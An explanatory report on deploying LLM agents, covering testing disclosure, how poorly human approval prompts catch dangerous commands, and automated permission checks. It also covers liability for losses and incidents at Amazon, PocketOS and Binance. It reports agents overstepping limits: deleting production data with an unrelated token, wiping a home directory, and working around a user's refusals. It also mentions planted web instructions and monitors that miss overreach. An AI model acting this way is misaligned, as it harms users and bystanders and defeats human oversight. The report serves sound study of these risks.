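Limits may persuade people to give agents more freedom. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned greater reliability, and 59% mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of what the agent was doing, or a way to contain or undo its mistakes. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access and delete, to avoid supervising every action. Such users would find a less restricted product less useful because they would trust it with less work.

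### Evidence from other developers

All 35 developers worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and AI governance software. They had volunteered to discuss risks they had already tried to reduce, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers. If even they lacked guidance and reliable tests, teams with less support may be worse off. But the counts don't measure how common each problem is across the industry. Three IBM employees coded the interviews, although they discussed the analysis with researchers outside the company.

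Developers outside IBM also distrust their tests. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. Eighteen said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether their agent's work was good. One had run the same model with the same software twice and got different scores, so they couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or a flaw in their design. Results can also go out of date when the supplier updates the model, even if the team has changed nothing.

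Some of these builders knew they were taking risks. One said that everyone knew it was dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits outside the prompt, for instance by blocking certain tool calls. In their follow-up survey of 80 builders, about 81% of those who rated this practice considered it effective. Ways to prevent such an accident therefore exist, at least in part, but teams sometimes don't use them because they fear losing performance.

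Controls can also become unnecessary. One builder said that rules written to compensate for a weak model became "shackles" once the model improved. Removing these rules may be sensible, but a team that doesn't trust its tests will struggle to tell an obsolete rule from one that still prevents a rare disaster.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly put correct output ahead of security, and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep the system secure. Read-only access protects against unwanted changes but doesn't by itself prevent leaks, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

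Developers also disagree about which risks are theirs to fix. Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, gave invented dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell agents. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most participants rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy. Many appealed instead to the law, company policy or business practice. One software engineer placed responsibility on the user, asking whether OneNote would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. Others emphasised technical safeguards or argued that AI should meet a higher moral standard than the law requires.

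The study had 11 participants and used hypothetical cases, so it can't show which attitude is most common. It does suggest why a risk can go unfixed even if everyone involved knows about it. The IBM developers were similarly divided. One thought an office worker would be to blame if the agent worked badly, while another said a company shouldn't fire an employee for the agent's mistake.

### What users worry about

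People who install agents must make their own choices about risk, often with less information than developers have. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined what OpenClaw users wrote about the agent. Of 2,425 posts about limiting its reach, 30% concerned exposure to risk and 24% concerned how well it did its tasks. The risk users described was the access they had given the agent to files, passwords and networks, not harm they had suffered. They had set this access when they installed the agent, so a careless choice then could affect every later task.

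Many software practitioners say they are more careful when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was unexpected. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Wu and colleagues found that worry doesn't reliably lead to caution. Of their respondents, 68% were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking personal data, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. More concerned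 respondents didn't use more safeguards, though they were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts.

The results give little reason to expect that more warnings alone would change behaviour. But they don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Only 46 respondents knew of none, and people with more demanding projects may both hear about more incidents and have less time to review requests. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be reasonable.

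Respondents were also most relaxed about letting agents access the internet, outside services or connected tools, which can be riskier than it looks. Some 36% often allowed this without close review, compared with 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files. A web page can contain a planted instruction, so an agent that has already read a sensitive file may be most dangerous when it makes an ordinary-looking web request.

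### What developers disclose about safety tests

Buyers and users could choose more carefully if they knew what developers had tested. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of public safety information, such as guardrails and any outside testing, on each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

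Researchers who reviewed 30 agents found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without comparable information about safety. Only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document that describes a system's risks and how the developer tested for them. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

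Disclosure varied widely. Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of information for Claude Code, but only one kind each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. Among products for businesses, 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Companies that sell agents to businesses tended to publish security certificates instead of tests of the agent's behaviour. HubSpot, for example, said that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent product, but gave no method or results. Platforms on which customers build their own agents often left those customers to add guardrails.

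A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used public information and corrections from the developers, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some developers may share results privately with large customers, and others have probably published more since 2025. Still, Staufer and colleagues compare the pattern to a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general safety principles but only some of the evidence needed to judge the risks.

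The interviews with developers suggest a less calculated explanation: a team that doesn't trust its own test results has little it can confidently publish. But a company with clear and embarrassing results would also have reason to publish nothing. Without access to the tests, someone choosing an agent can't tell these companies apart.

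## Whether people supervising agents catch what testing missed

A company that can't find out how well a developer tested an agent can still have a person supervise it. Deployers often justify limited testing this way, reasoning that someone who approves each step should catch a failure that testing missed before the agent acts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calls human approval of risky actions the "de-facto safety response" in software for building agents.

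The view that most deployments are reasonable bets depends heavily on whether human supervisors catch the failures that testing missed. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one task out of 1,000. If its reviewer catches 90% of these attempts, one task in 10,000 ends in damage. If the reviewer catches 14%, the figure is about one in 1,160, so the company pays for supervision but runs almost the same risk as it would without it.

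### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve it.

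Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check it was planning to use in place of prompts, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed (about 5%), so requiring approval from both the check and a person would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

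A check that blocked every command would score 100% on dangerous ones, so its error rate on harmless ones matters too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees, in which the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls.

Anthropic was justifying a product change, so a poor result for human reviewers suited it. With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like developers at work. They weren't working on their own code, and anyone who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to worry about a deletion. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes. A developer protecting a live database would probably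 refuse more often, but the refusal rate would have to be several times higher for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

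This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make that mode look worse. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, and the systems flag all ten. If they flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

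### Fifty dangerous requests a day

Suppose a company has 1,000 developers who each see 100 permission prompts a day, and one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous. Together they would see 50 dangerous prompts a day. At the refusal rate in the experiment, they would refuse about seven and approve about 43. If the automated check performed as it did in the experiment, it would let through five or six.

Each developer, though, gets a dangerous request only about once a month. Reading every prompt for ten seconds would take 17 minutes a day, or more than five and a half hours for each dangerous command. The company might consider that time well spent if one such command could destroy a customer database, but the developer sees only interruptions that nearly always turn out to be harmless.

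Asking about fewer actions could therefore be just as safe. Suppose the company could pick out the ten riskiest prompts in each developer's 100, and these included 40 of the 50 dangerous requests. If developers refused 17% of those 40, the same rate as testers early in a session, they would still stop about seven, and each developer would have 90 fewer prompts to answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models reviewer fatigue and reaches a stronger conclusion, that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. The result comes from the model, not from a study of human reviewers, and it depends on being able to pick out the risky actions.

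### What people approve in real use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they are careless. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of prompts because almost all of them are harmless. Developers who refused 3% would turn down 3,000 requests a day. At most 50 of those would be dangerous, so most refusals would have some other reason.

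Users respond very differently when Claude presents a plan describing the changes it proposes to make. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do exercise judgement when a request comes at a natural pause and concerns the direction of the work. Plans are also more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edited files give reviewers the most information, while the most common prompts in products typically show a single raw command.

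The 39% doesn't measure how much danger users caught, however. Claude Code offers "keep planning" as one of the answers to a plan, so users may reject a plan only because they want a different design. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined than others to read it. And a sound plan can still lead to a harmful action. The office manager whose agent deleted the lease would have approved a plan to remove old project files, because the mistake would have shown up only in a list of the 312 matches.

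A permission prompt might not have shown that list either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script.

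Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information for a sensible decision (some involved both). These counts can't show how often review works, because a user who refuses a bad command rarely files a report. They do show that noticing harm after it happens is often not enough to undo it. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

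Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off in June 2026, and almost half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python code. A deployer that assumes its staff approve each step may therefore be wrong.

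### Why attention fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem among operators who supervise automated factories and aircraft and take over when something goes wrong. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, and asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

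Unlike a quiet display, a permission prompt requires a response, but Bainbridge doubted that forcing operators to respond would keep them attentive. Some plants made operators log instrument readings, and she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking "approve" takes even less thought than writing down a number.

She also explained why an attentive supervisor may still make a poor decision. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who only monitors an automated plant lacks that knowledge when an emergency starts. A developer who looks up from other work to approve the fortieth step of an agent's task is in a similar position. They may understand the command but not know why the agent proposed it or what the agent has already changed.

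Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of how people supervise automated systems and use computerised advice. They found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent people from relying too heavily on imperfect advice, and that teams make the same mistake. Reminding people to read prompts carefully, or adding a second approver, is therefore unlikely to help much. Developers often use agents so that they can do other work at the same time, which is when monitoring suffers most.

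In a study of 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe having supervised an agent less closely but might not recognise it at the time. This makes self-reported habits hard to interpret. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One developer said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." A manager who asks staff whether they review their agents' actions could easily get an honest but inaccurate answer.

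### When people catch more

In an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

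Yan described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and participants had only 18 decisions to make. More than a third of the actions were ones they might want to stop, which gave them a reason to pay attention, but harmful requests are far rarer in ordinary use. The two figures also measure different things, since calling an airport unasked is much less serious than running a destructive command. Most participants allowed that call, but 35% let the assistant read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work file.

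Another group set general rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. This group blocked overreach about 20 percentage points less often than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is less certain. Participants felt about equally in control under each arrangement, so feeling in control is a poor sign that supervision is working.

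Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides approving single actions, the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. These methods require attention at different times. A limit on which folders an agent can open keeps working while the developer is away. Reviewing finished code gives the developer more context than reviewing a single command, but it comes too late if the agent has already emailed a customer.

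Refusing an agent's request does not always stop what the user objected to. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

### Automated approval as a deployment decision

Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of the automated check, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described asking users to approve every file edit and command as "a safe default". Five months later, the company published evidence that people approve a majority of dangerous commands. Human approval, too, was widely used before anyone had published a good measurement of how often it failed.

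The automated check was at first the default only on individual and team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though organisations using the configuration for American health-privacy law still started with manual approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak give much the same reason in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, that people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

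By making the automated check the default, the developer decides to deploy agents with less human involvement for everyone who doesn't change the setting. Users can return to manual approval, and administrators can turn the check off for a whole organisation. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that the alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

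The change also has commercial benefits. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company says that teams using the automated check submit about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Competition and the safety evidence both favoured the change, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

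An automated check is probably an improvement for someone who was clicking through every prompt or had turned the prompts off, but less clearly so for a careful reviewer. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the company called it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Willison (2026) accepts that it is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through. He wants more independent evidence that it resists prompt injection, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

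Independent testing gives some reason for his caution. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the automated checks in three products approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the user's authority, mostly because the user's request hadn't stated the limits. Anthropic itself warns that its check "does not guarantee safety" and advises users to review sensitive operations personally. But users now see few prompts, so to follow this advice they have to recognise those operations before the agent reaches them.

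## Who bears the losses, and whether failures change later decisions

When neither testing nor supervision stops an agent's mistake, someone bears the loss. If it is the deployer, it has good reason to limit what its agents can access. If most of the loss falls on customers or strangers, deploying early can be worth the risk for the company but not for society as a whole.

### How contracts divide a loss

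Standard terms for business software commonly cap a supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many also rule out compensation for lost profits. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small business usually accepts the standard ones. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap, for example after gross negligence.

Suppose a company sells booking software to 40 garages for $100 a month each. The company's coding agent deletes the garages' records, and each garage spends $5,000 rebuilding them, for a total of $200,000. The company pays $200 a month for the agent and $500 a month for hosting. If every contract has the 12-month limit and everyone claims the maximum, the parties share the loss as follows.

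| Party | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| The 40 garages | $152,000 |
| The booking company (the deployer) | $39,600 |
| The hosting company | $6,000 |
| The agent's developer | $2,400 |

The garages would probably recover less than this, because few people hire a lawyer over $1,200.

The deployer bears about a fifth of the loss, so it can profit from a less reliable agent. When an agent saved $20 per task and a serious mistake cost $5,000, a company that paid for its own mistakes needed a failure rate below 1 in 250 to come out ahead. If it pays only $1,000 per mistake, it needs a rate below 1 in 50. At a true rate of 1 in 100, it gains an average of $10 per task while everyone else loses $40. It also needs only about 150 trial tasks without a failure, instead of 750, to be 95% confident that the agent saves it money. In the game with two competing firms, bearing only part of the loss can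 bring L below the threshold above which waiting pays.

The possibility of bankruptcy has a similar effect. If one task in 100,000 causes $5 million of damage, the average damage is $50 per task. But a company with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 per task.

Failures can damage a deployer's reputation. Customers who lose money may leave, so the deployer can lose more than its contracts require it to pay. This gives it more reason to protect its regular customers than to protect strangers.

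### Liability law and insurance

People who have no contract with the deployer must rely mainly on tort law, which governs compensation for harm. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when only the company has the agent's logs. Many courts in common-law countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a victim who lost only money might have no claim against the agent's developer.

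A deployer can't easily escape liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong fare advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

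Many legal scholars think AI's unpredictability calls for new liability rules. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law mostly suits agents already and needs only targeted changes. Courts have long dealt with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American manufacturers are generally liable for such defects however careful they were, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence.

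Making companies pay for all the harm they cause can also discourage useful deployments. Suppose a task is worth $5 to the deployer and $15 to its customers, and causes $10 of harm on average. The task is worth doing because its total benefit of $20 exceeds the harm, but a deployer that paid for all the harm would lose an average of $5 each time and stop. Herbosch considers such benefits to others one of the few areas where AI poses a distinct problem for liability law.

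Insurance could make deployers more careful if insurers charged more for riskier agents. But an insurer needs to know the failure rate to set a price. If it knows only that the rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected cost of a $5,000 mistake is anywhere from 50 cents to $50 per task. The insurer may then charge a high price, insist on controls such as backups, or refuse to cover agents. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies usually didn't cover deleted data anyway, because data doesn't count as tangible property under them. Cyber and professional liability policies may cover it, depending on their wording. A deployer that hasn't checked its policies may wrongly believe it is insured.

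### Which duties reach deployers

Most of the new American state laws on AI safety apply to companies that develop the most capable models, not to businesses that use agents. The table also includes two broader European laws.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; the largest must also publish safety frameworks |
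| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Commission annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs |
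| EU, revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Compensate private individuals for harm from defective products |

The New York details come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and the Illinois audit rule from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

These laws would give the garages little protection. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so losing a booking database falls far below the threshold. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary coding or invoicing. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The revised Product Liability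 Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for destroyed data, but not for data they use professionally.

Older laws cover some failures by LLM agents. Under EU data protection law, accidentally destroying personal data counts as a breach, and the company responsible usually has to notify the regulator within 72 hours, whether an agent or an employee made the mistake.

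### Amazon's outage and its disputed review

Amazon developed and deployed the Kiro agent and employed the engineers who used it, so it had no outside supplier to blame for the 13-hour outage in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to delete the environment. Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions and called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company also said that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

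Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete the environment, so the agent's decision can be a cause too. Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a commercial reason to blame access settings.

The loss was small. The outage affected only one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A senior employee told the Financial Times that two such outages had occurred in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable", but Amazon called the report of a second one entirely false. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon's new peer review rule didn't specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access for agents.

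A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times reported that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from an internal document before a meeting about the incidents. Ars Technica reported on sign-off by senior engineers, but Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

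Documents obtained by CNBC suggest that Amazon did tighten its checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who later closed KiroRank, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the retail site. If the extra checks applied to all such changes, whether or not AI was involved, Amazon's denial could be literally true, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the rules.

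### PocketOS and its suppliers

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane, the founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

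When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The agent produced this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The episode is better evidence that written instructions alone can't protect a database.

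The damage spread to people who had never chosen to use the agent. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping its clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed and Railway for accepting a destructive command without confirmation, and he contacted lawyers. He also wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tokens with narrower access existed, but Railway conceded that its setup process hadn't made the right choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but commands sent directly by software took effect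 at once.

Railway eventually recovered the data. It now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, delays the deletion of backups, and is reviewing how it presents the different kinds of token. Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some responsibility. Legal scholars sometimes argue that losses should fall on whoever could have prevented them most cheaply. Railway may well fit that description, because one change to its software protects all its customers, whichever agent they use.

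PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping a recent copy of its database with another company. Crane advised other Railway customers to check whether they had such a copy, but his five demands for change were all aimed at suppliers. In August he told Aquino (2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*) that existing security practices across the industry weren't ready for computers that make decisions in a split second.

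### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was far larger, but the role of AI in it is harder to assess. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), it began in June 2026, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September they invited another engineer to a fake job interview and sent a coding test that contained malware.

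On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and took about $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

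Landymore's headline attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding", or programming by telling an AI what to build. That overstates the role of vibe coding, since the fake advertisement could just as easily have caught someone installing Homebrew for another reason. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only new part of the attack was its use of the victim's own AI tool. The other steps used familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and "none of it required a model", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he benefits from attention to fake interviews.

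How much of the loss was due to the AI tool depends on whether the attackers could have reached those two computers without it. The tool may only have saved them time, but if they needed it, giving that one internal tool narrower access might have prevented the largest loss in this section.

Unlike the garages' supplier, Binance promised to cover all its customers' losses. According to Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, other companies quickly froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen funds, leaving Binance with a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion. By 3 November the amount frozen or intercepted had risen to $2.85 billion. Binance covered part of the loss from reserves meant to stabilise its derivatives business, leaving less for that purpose. Customers also had to wait while Binance suspended withdrawals, although it restored them for major currencies within days.

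In this case the deployer bore most of the loss but hadn't prevented it. The prospect of losses can make a company more careful only about dangers it recognises, and few companies would have thought that someone could use an internal AI tool to get at their customers' money.

Binance has since promised to give employees access only to the information they need for their jobs. It also plans sandboxes on company devices, practice attacks and three outside audits. Its co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push earlier in the year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), a report from a small news outlet.

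### Patching and learning

So far, most of the documented responses are patches. Railway and Amazon made it harder for an agent, or a person, to repeat a particular kind of damage. These changes are useful, partly because they work even if nobody understands why the agent failed. But a delayed deletion or a second reviewer doesn't require a company to learn more about an agent before deploying it, and Amazon kept measuring how much its engineers used AI.

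Publicity seems to have prompted these changes more than liability did. Railway changed its software within days of Crane's post, long before any court could have ruled. If a company's agent deletes a database and nobody outside hears about it, the company feels much less of that pressure, and its suppliers may never learn that their product needs fixing.

Companies do limit their agents, though not necessarily because of past failures. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (September 2026) reported that companies were restricting agents because they assumed the agents could stray from their instructions. It cited a survey of 500 large organisations by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access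 to sensitive data. But Infosys and HfS published the survey earlier in the year, so it can't show how companies reacted to the summer's incidents. The drop between July and August in VentureBeat's survey followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it is better evidence of a reaction, though still weak.

Other figures suggest that the restrictions often fail or come too late. Over half of British firms in one survey said that an agent had "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). However, "gone rogue" can describe anything from a wrong email to a deleted database, and TechRadar tagged the article with the name of Dataiku, which sells AI software. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the AI security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but this count doesn't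 show how often agents fail.

Binance's reversal comes closest to learning, because the company changed a general policy on access and not just the route the thieves had used. But it had already strictly separated its departments after a 2019 breach, then loosened some permissions when it wanted employees to use more AI.
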